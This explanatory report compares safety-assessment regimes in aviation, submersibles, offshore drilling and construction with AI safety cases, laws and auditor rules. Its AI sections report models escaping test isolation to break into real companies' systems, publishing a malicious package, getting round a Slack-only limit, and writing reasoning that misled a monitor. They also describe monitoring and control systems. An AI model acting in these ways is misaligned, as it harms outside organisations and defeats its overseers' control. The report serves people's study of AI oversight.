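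The act kept delegation, and Boeing still pays the people who represent the FAA. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, leaving managers fewer ways to retaliate against members. Managers could still do so through pay and the order of furloughs.

The FAA had also taken back the task of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, which confirms that the aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing lost the right to issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production faults. FAA officials tried to return this right in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight,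 which halted the attempt.

The next attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA reported comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the right to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and the FAA (2026) said that its inspectors would spend more of their time looking for problems earlier in production. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

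Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's results with its own, which few regulators can do when they decide whom to trust. But the FAA gave no defect counts with its decision, and Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was comparing the results. The trial also tested only whether finished aircraft matched the approved design. The 737 MAX aircraft that crashed could have passed that test, because the fault was in the design.

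### The Titan's missing reviewer

Unlike Boeing, OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, avoided outside approval of its submersible Titan altogether. On 18 June 2023 the Titan's hull collapsed about 3,350 metres down, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the disaster was preventable and that the main cause was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice.

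Submersible owners usually get outside approval from a classification society, a private body that writes technical rules for ships. The society checks the design, certifies the materials, inspects the construction and returns for regular surveys. The American Bureau of Shipping had classed about 100 submersibles, including OceanGate's first. OceanGate never applied to have the Titan classed. It also did not register the vessel with any country, although it told a court through its lawyer that the Titan was registered in the Bahamas.

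The Titan had a hull of carbon fibre glued to titanium ends. The bureau's rules do not allow carbon fibre for this purpose, though they have provisions for new ideas. Builders could also submit a case under a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, with an independent body witnessing the tests. One requirement is to pressurise a full-scale hull again and again to its working limit. The number of dives the builder may then make is half the number of test cycles, minus 1,000. To get approval for 100 dives, a builder would need:

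(100 + 1,000) × 2 = 2,200 cycles

Before OceanGate took passengers to the Titanic, at 3,840 metres, the Titan's final hull had made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres.

In a 2019 blog post, "Why Isn't TITAN Classed?", OceanGate argued that approval took years and that bringing outsiders up to speed was "anathema" to rapid innovation. Its better argument was that most accidents come from human error, and that a classification society inspects a vessel at most once a year and does not check whether the crew follows procedures. OceanGate said it managed these daily risks with a 25-point assessment before each dive.

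That is a fair criticism of relying on classification alone, but the Coast Guard's account of the dive planning shows that OceanGate's substitute did little. The mission director, who was in charge of each dive, had to complete a plan at least eight hours ahead. It included a "Risk Index" from 0 to 100, based on factors such as the weather, the location and the crew. The last dive scored 35, and the average for the Titanic dives was 36. Investigators could not reproduce the figure from OceanGate's own form, and found nothing indicating whether 35 was high or low. Former employees thought that Rush, the mission director and perhaps the pilot had set the scores.

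OceanGate also had a rule that three "strikes", such as worse weather than forecast or the late replacement of a key person, would cancel a dive. The U.S. Coast Guard found no dive that the company had cancelled under this rule. The checklist before each dive had 105 items, but none covered the hull or the system that monitored it. That system had recorded signs of serious damage after a loud bang on a dive in July 2022, but OceanGate did not act on them.

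The crew's qualifications were no better documented. OceanGate had three levels of pilot, but no records showing how anyone had reached them, and many sections of its pilot manual still read "TBD". A former operations director testified that the company once aimed to qualify pilots in a single day. Rush held a Coast Guard captain's credential for small vessels on inland waters. To get it, OceanGate stated the Titan's size as 26 gross tons, but the Coast Guard later estimated it at 4. The United States has no credential specifically for submersible pilots, though those who carry passengers in Coast Guard-certified submersibles in Hawaii and Guam must hold a captain's credential and pass medical, background and drug checks.

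Better pilots could not have prevented the Titan's hull from failing. OceanGate lacked someone with the knowledge and authority to ground the submersible. Its manual called for a director of safety, but nobody could tell investigators who held the post, and several employees thought it was Rush by default. Rush dismissed the director of operations, who had inspected the first hull and objected, and the director of engineering, who had refused to approve a Titanic expedition in it. The mission director reported to Rush, who sometimes overruled decisions while piloting the submersible.

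The Coast Guard's investigators recommended requiring American submersibles that carry anyone but the owner to meet a recognised classification society's standards. They also wanted companies to send the local Coast Guard office a dive plan and an emergency plan before operating. The classification rule would address the hull. The dive plan resembles the notification for an offshore well, and would help only if someone at the office could tell a good plan from a bad one.

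At present the Coast Guard might struggle to do that. Its submersible guidance dates from 1993, and its investigators found that the agency lacked specialists. Industry leaders told them that a depth limit of 150 feet (about 46 metres) for inspected passenger submersibles discouraged legitimate operators and might encourage others to evade the rules. Canada's oversight had gaps too. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that the transport department knew the Titan was sailing from a Canadian port but did not know it was unregistered, and never inspected it.

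### Government-approved reviewers offshore

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well that can seal it and cut through the drill pipe. The one on the Macondo well failed to stop the flow in 2010. Companies drilling offshore in the United States had to hire independent third parties to verify their blowout preventers, for instance to check that the blades could cut the pipe in use. In April 2016 the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), issued a rule that would have required companies to use organisations it had approved.

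BSEE wanted assurance that the reviewers were technically capable and independent of the companies and manufacturers whose equipment they checked. The requirement was to take effect a year after BSEE published a list of approved organisations, but it never published one.

In May 2019, under a new administration, BSEE removed the requirement. It argued that independent third parties were already doing the work and that it would probably have approved the same firms, so approval would add cost without making wells safer. Companies may use a classification society, a licensed engineering firm or a registered professional engineer. Environmental groups, which sued over the wider changes to the rule, objected that the government was giving up a safeguard it had adopted because of Macondo.

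BSEE's argument that companies would have hired the same firms anyway is weaker than it looks. A firm that needs the regulator's approval has a reason to refuse poor work, just as a blaster with a certificate to lose does. The scheme never began, so there is no record of whether BSEE would have withdrawn approval from lax firms. In 2023 it took the smaller step of requiring companies to submit their reviewer's qualifications with the permit application.

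### When the state issues the certificate

Having the regulator do the assessment would remove the company's influence over the reviewer. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that private bodies had certified construction products too readily, partly because they needed to keep the manufacturers as customers, and it recommended that a new construction regulator assess products and issue the certificates itself.

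The UK government agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test and certify products or issue certificates of compliance. Doing so would "create a new conflict of interest within the regulator", the government explained in its September 2026 progress report. If the regulator certified a cladding panel that later burned too easily, it would have to investigate a failure that was partly its own, and could protect its reputation by blaming the builder or acting slowly. If a private company certifies the panel instead, that company has a financial reason to approve it, but the regulator has no stake in defending the certificate.

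The government proposes instead that certifying bodies should need a licence from the national regulator, follow a statutory code and act independently of commercial interests. The regulator could oversee the whole process and penalise bodies that break the rules. This resembles the arrangement that BSEE abandoned, in which the state approves the reviewers but the companies still pay them. Consultation on the wider reforms closed in May 2026, and in September the government was still refining its proposals.

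## What a per-deployment assessment would cover in AI

Someone has to decide what a risk assessment covers before anyone can check it. This is easier for a blast or a well, which has a definite place, start and end, than for an AI model. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or actions, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once on unrelated tasks. The danger depends on both the model and what each copy can access.

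*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on the most capable ("frontier") models, defines deployment as "releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie safety cases for AI to deployment "in a given context". On either view, a model safe enough to draft letters needs a separate safety case before it runs a payment system. But training and testing a model do not clearly count as deployment. In 2026 models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and a rule that covered only deployments would not have applied to those incidents.

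### Five candidates for "the operation"

A training run creates the hazard. Many of the runs that worry developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The tasks, scoring and tools vary, and the model gains abilities during the run. An assessment written on the first day therefore describes a weaker model than the one the run produces.

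The researchers in charge know the plan but may not know every task. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, froze changes to its training environments (simulated workplaces with tasks and a scoring rule) for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that rewarded cheating.

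A developer can undo a bad stretch of training by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model, but this does not reverse anything the model has already done to outside computers. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a copy saved three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. An assessment can therefore still change a training run after it has started, if somebody is monitoring the run.

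A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Developers often switch off safeguards for these tests to see the model's full ability. The practice network, instructions, tools and length vary from test to test. The people involved often each know only part of the set-up, because an outside firm may build the network while the developer supplies the model.

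When a developer's own staff use a model, the risk depends on the access they give it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on a Chinese technology site, reports that a model may reach more of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems once OpenAI staff start using it. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of an experimental model that could work alone for long periods. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free* reported that staff had told the model to use only Slack, but it found a way to post on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited use. Only the developer knows these details, so outsiders depend on what it discloses.

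Public release is a clear point at which to make a decision. The developer knows the model, its safeguards and its test results, but cannot know everything people will ask it to do. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. The single assessment that stopped the release would have had to cover every user if OpenAI had gone ahead.

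Deployment conditions vary most between customers' applications. A travel agency might let a model answer questions from a public brochure, while a bank lets the same model move money between accounts. The worst outcome for the agency is a wrong answer, but the bank could lose its customers' savings. The bank knows which accounts the model can reach and who checks its work, but not how the developer trained the model or which faults appeared in testing. The rig owner and the oil company divide their knowledge in much the same way, so offshore law requires a document from each.

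The most useful unit to assess in AI is a model version in a particular setting. The setting includes the tools and networks the model can reach, the safeguards, the kind of task, the people it could harm, and whoever can stop it. Together these define the limits of the assessment. Using a model ten times as often for the same task might require only a review of the total risk. Giving it internet access needs a new assessment because it changes what can go wrong, as switching to managed-pressure drilling does in a well.

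### What the law asks for

California and the EU both require documents from the largest developers. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires a large developer to review its general safety framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of an old one, before or when it deploys that model (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12).

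The framework must cover catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. One summary can cover all the developer's internal use.

Under *California SB 53* (2025), giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer therefore need not publish a report before sending a test partner a model that lacks its usual safeguards.

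The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release, and update it when the argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a serious incident.

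For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The code allows less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed in full. The developer must show this with quick tests and know of no difference that would raise the risk. This is a generic assessment, and it depends on the company recognising the difference that matters, as the screening questions for nuclear plants do.

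The AI Act also requires some organisations to assess how certain "high-risk" AI systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, and must update it when the facts change.

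Of the legal duties described here, this one comes closest to a per-deployment assessment. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027. It will not cover most companies that use AI agents, and it concerns people's rights more than accidents such as a break-in.

### What the companies add

Many developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. A company subject to both the European and Californian laws need not write everything twice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines their requirements in one company-wide document, with separate reports for individual models.

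Anthropic's February 2026 policy provides for a risk report every three to six months that considers the company's models and safeguards together. The August 2026 report also covers how Anthropic monitors the coding agents its staff use. Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, and before some large-scale internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

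OpenAI goes furthest towards assessing single operations. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Once staff and customers use the model, its trained behaviour and the controls built into the product matter more. A model that passed the review for research may therefore not be safe enough to run on an employee's computer.

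OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation, or a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers should review the case, each with a veto, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for the case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

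By November, OpenAI also required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as producing text. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system that controls these jobs. Each job gets a number, and the software checks that the job is still authorised whenever it needs output from a model. If somebody stops the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every job stops.

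Control Room resembles a permit-to-work system in which the equipment enforces the permits. On Piper Alpha, the night shift could start pump A even though the permit for work on its valve was suspended. Control Room can block a job, but it cannot evaluate the quality of the job's safety case.

| Document | What one document covers | What triggers a new one or an update |
|---|---|---|
| California safety framework | The company | Yearly review |
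| California model report | One model version | A new or substantially modified model |
| California internal-use summary | All internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| EU model report | One model | Release, material changes, usually six months for the most capable |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | One organisation's use of a system | First use, or changed facts |
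| Anthropic risk report | The company's models together | Every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind safety case | One model at a critical level | Release and some large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI safety review | One model at one stage | Moving to the next stage |
| OpenAI research safety case | One or more research jobs | A new job that uses an agent |

None of the legal documents has to describe the set-up of a particular capability test. In 2026 that was where several serious failures began.

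### The tests that reached the internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. All four happened in tests built by one partner, the security firm Irregular.

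Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. The written instructions to the model stated that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither knew this until the review in July.

In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the roughly one hour it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to get further into its systems.

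An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

An assessor who had visited each set-up beforehand could have asked six simple questions.

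| Question | What was true |
|---|---|
| Can a machine inside the test reach the internet? | Yes |
| Do the invented names belong to anyone real? | At least one did |
| Can the model reach the practice target? | Not always |
| Which systems and actions does the prompt rule out? | None |
| Who watches the run and can stop it? | Reviewers mostly checked samples afterwards |
| Who is responsible for the network? | The two companies had misunderstood each other |

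Writing down the answers would not have been enough, because the prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access, and an assessor who trusted it would have copied the mistake into the risk assessment. The assessor would have had to try opening an outside website from inside the test, which takes a minute. Similarly, the Nimrod's paperwork was no substitute for inspecting its hot duct.

The reason to ask about the practice target is less obvious. In at least two of the tests, the model could not reach the fictional company, or had trouble reaching it, and started looking elsewhere. An unsolvable exercise therefore makes an open connection more dangerous. An assessor who checked the exercise and the connection separately might have rated each a minor defect.

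Anthropic now asks its partners to do most of this. They must verify the isolation before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor the run as it happens. The prompt must also give any limits as instructions. If the network is misconfigured, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

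A report on the model could not have revealed the open connection, the borrowed company name or the missing limits, because none of these was a property of the model. The test also ran without Mythos 5's usual safeguards, which a report on the public version would describe. Anthropic found that those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A reader of the model's public documents would therefore have misjudged the risk in the test.

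The risk also depended on the model. When Anthropic recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. An assessment of the set-up should therefore base the strength of containment on the model's record. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed this risk because none had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

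The six questions would not have prevented every failure of that summer. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so the test would have passed a check for open connections. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. An assessment of that test would have needed to state which actions were allowed and how the testers would stop the others.

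### Too many deployments, changing too fast

Nobody could write a separate assessment for every use of a model. Spending half an hour on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would have taken about 70,500 hours, or more than 40 people working for a year, and customers' uses far outnumber those runs. Developers also change things quickly, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was making training environments faster than its automated checks and staff could vet them.

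Runs do not need separate assessments if they share a network, a prompt and a monitor. Even if each assessment took two days, 200 different test set-ups would take 400 working days, or about a year for two people. Developers can also group customers' applications. A developer could write a generic assessment for assistants that read public documents and reply in text, but cannot send email, spend money or change records. A shop whose assistant stays within those limits would only have to confirm that it does. If the shop wanted the assistant to issue refunds, it would need an assessment of the refunds.

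Software can enforce many of these limits, an advantage over a drone company's promise not to fly over crowds. An assistant without permission to spend money cannot spend it, unless it finds a way round the control. But as with any generic assessment, a mistake is repeated in every use. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests by one partner with the same wrong assumption about the network, so a careful assessment of the partner's shared system would have been more useful than a quick look at each test.

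An AI developer can stop jobs and assess them individually in an emergency. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted the research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. In August, a significant number were still waiting for system upgrades, and OpenAI said the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays.

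The other answer to rapid change is to audit continuously, using software that monitors models' behaviour for departures from the assessed limits. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. Fifteen systems had run Mythos 5's malicious package in about an hour, so a response at that speed could have come too late. For its tests and training, Anthropic built a faster check that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

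Auditing this much AI work requires automation. When Anthropic widened its search, it scanned about 481 million records, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million. A person reading one a minute would need about 90 working years to review them, so Claude did the second pass. But Anthropic's earlier automated search had missed the set of records that contained the fourth incident.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead the monitor that watches it. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A reviewer who shares the author's assumption has the same problem, and the same remedy applies. At least one monitor should see only the actions and their results.

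### Claims that the evidence cannot yet support

A safety case for a bridge can rely on tested materials and known loads. For AI, the evidence consists largely of tests of behaviour, which can miss failures that are rare per session but frequent across a large deployment. If a developer runs 10,000 test sessions without a serious failure, it can be 95 per cent confident, as with the drone flights, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers then start a million sessions a day, up to about 300 serious failures a day would still be consistent with the test.

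Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might behave well in a real network, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

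OpenAI accepts that its own documents fall short. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was also uneasy that they list risks one by one, since a list leaves out whatever its writer failed to imagine. The guidelines partly address this with "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how.

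Engineers can test the claim that nothing inside a test environment can reach the internet, but present methods cannot show that a model will never attack a real company. OpenAI tests the first claim by having its strongest models keep trying to break out. Such a claim can still be false. On 20 September 2026, about a month after OpenAI announced tighter network controls, a research model got limited internet access through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. But the breach clearly disproved the claim, and OpenAI knew what to repair.

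A developer that cannot yet argue that a model is safe in general can make a narrower case for a contained setting. The argument weakens as the model gets more access, because safety then depends on the model's behaviour rather than on containment. If the developer cannot support a case for wider access, it should keep the model in its current setting, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Numerical estimates can help to compare settings, but their uncertainty should be stated. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says that its approach to manipulation of people is at an early stage.

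### Researchers arguing for their own model

Nancy Leveson's objection that a safety case invites its writer to look for supporting evidence also applies to AI, and Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 gives an example. The company trained one version with environments that teach a model to accept failure when the only way to succeed is to break a rule, and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Some staff suspected that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, but now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

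The evidence was weak in both directions, and people accepted the version they liked, which didn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A nuclear engineer faces the same temptation when the data are too noisy to tell whether a change makes a malfunction "more than minimally" likely.

In its first report on the incidents, in July, Anthropic also leaned towards the more favourable explanation. It judged them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after experiments with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims. The correction shows that a company can revise its own findings, but it took about six weeks and far more work than most incidents will get.

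Giving several managers a veto helps only if one of them is willing to be unpopular, and all of them work for the company that wants to finish the run. A developer can also reduce the bias by deciding in advance which result will make it stop. OpenAI's guidelines suggest such blocking thresholds for one problem, a model that recognises when it is being tested. If Anthropic had decided, before comparing the two versions of Mythos 5, that any drop in safety scores would block a version, it would have had to reject the more usable one or run enough further tests to find out whether the drop was real.

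## Who is competent to assess an AI system

Developers also bring in outsiders, called evaluators, to assess their models. An evaluator who tests a model and writes up the dangers is an assessor, and one who checks the developer's own account is a reviewer. Many evaluators do both jobs, and neither requires passing an examination.

### Staff, evaluators and government institutes

Developers' own employees have the most access to a model. They can study its inner workings and training records, and can start testing long before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. These employees are qualified rather than certified, because their employer decides whether they are competent.

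Many outside evaluators are small non-profits with one speciality. SecureBio, for example, tests what models can do in biology. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Evaluators usually get little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

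In September 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. They will see much more than SecureBio did, but Accenture has more to lose by upsetting Anthropic, because it has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses.

Government institutes do not depend on developers for money, but they have other weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, reported that the government had hired a CAISI director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior officials fired that person within days. CAISI's staff were also reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis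 over Anthropic's Mythos model. Ball was arguing for a position, but an institute that cannot keep a director is poorly placed to overrule a developer. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June to advise on its AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

### When the assessor uses a model

Models already do some of the assessing. Claude helped Anthropic search its own records for break-ins. OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to escape from its test environments. Outside evaluators also depend on models. METR investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, using a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

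METR could hardly have read everything by hand. But when a model reads the records and a person reads the model's summary, that person needs to know what the model tends to miss, as well as understand AI risk, to make a competent assessment.

An evaluator can hide 50 known incidents among the records and count how many the model reports. That measures how well it spots the kinds of incident people have thought of. To look for other kinds, people can read a random sample of the records that the model passed as harmless. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of those records contain an incident, though in a million records that could still mean about 10,000.

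A model from the same family as the system it assesses may also accept the bad reasoning that misled that system. One of Anthropic's monitors largely accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation. A model from another developer might be less likely to accept such claims, though developers train their models on much of the same text.

A certificate for AI assessors would have to cover the ability to supervise a model as well as knowledge of the subject. It would also go out of date quickly, because the model an assessor relies on may be out of use within a year, whereas the type of crane an operator is certified to use will be much the same in five years.

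### California's registry of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who may check AI systems. No other state had regulated this, according to *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a lawyers' summary published on Mondaq.

Under California's registry law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it checks the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A test that a developer commissions purely for its own information would probably not be covered.

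To register, auditors give their contact details, the laws they audit against, a description of up to 500 words, a procedure that names the standards they apply, and any certifications they hold, though none is required. The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, but the auditor decides whether they do, much as a British oil company decides whether its well examiner is competent. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

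The rules on independence are more detailed. Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months with material responsibility for the matter under audit. A reasonable fee from the client does not count as a conflict of interest.

The auditor's report must state what the audit left out and any material gaps in access, so an auditor who got four days instead of five would probably have to record that. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the client but does not require either of them to publish it.

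The registry law exempts licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules from its separate tests of independence and competence. The profession's rules are strict on both, but an accounting licence is not evidence that its holder understands AI models.

### Independent verification organisations

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors, that of independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency may grant this status to an auditor that has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise" and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge the developer a market-rate fee, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures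 for suspending IVOs, covering matters such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

The law leaves the hard question of what counts as good work for later. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI. In the final version, the agency draws up criteria with the help of working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

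| | Registry (AB 1405) | IVOs (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Lists auditors | Designates auditors with demonstrated expertise |
| Must an auditor take part? | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 | No |
| Who judges competence? | The auditor, unless someone complains | The state agency |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No |

Neither law certifies people by examination. Registration is a licence without a test of competence. IVO status is closer to accreditation, because the state recognises a body as fit to audit others. Someone working alone could apply for either, but the state would assess a business and its methods.

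Developers have one reason to use an auditor voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier proposal would have shielded developers that met the standards from liability.

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up both laws. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required, and open the registry in 2027.

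The order also set up a group of four experts, who had reported by 18 November. Their 85-page report proposes making much of this compulsory. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical expertise. The group also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that one aim is for auditors to assess risks accurately and not treat audits as a formality.

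These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. The legislature returns on 7 December.

### Pledges, a letter and four levels of assurance

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document at a meeting with President Trump, promising among other things to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, and evaluators told NPR that there are no agreed standards for how they work with developers or what their reports must include. As the promise is worded, a developer could probably keep it by giving one evaluator four days to do the work.

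Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for firmer terms in an open letter the same month. They want developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their findings and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Developers should also give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Otherwise, a company could replace its only evaluator after a critical report, and nobody could compare that evaluator's findings with another's.

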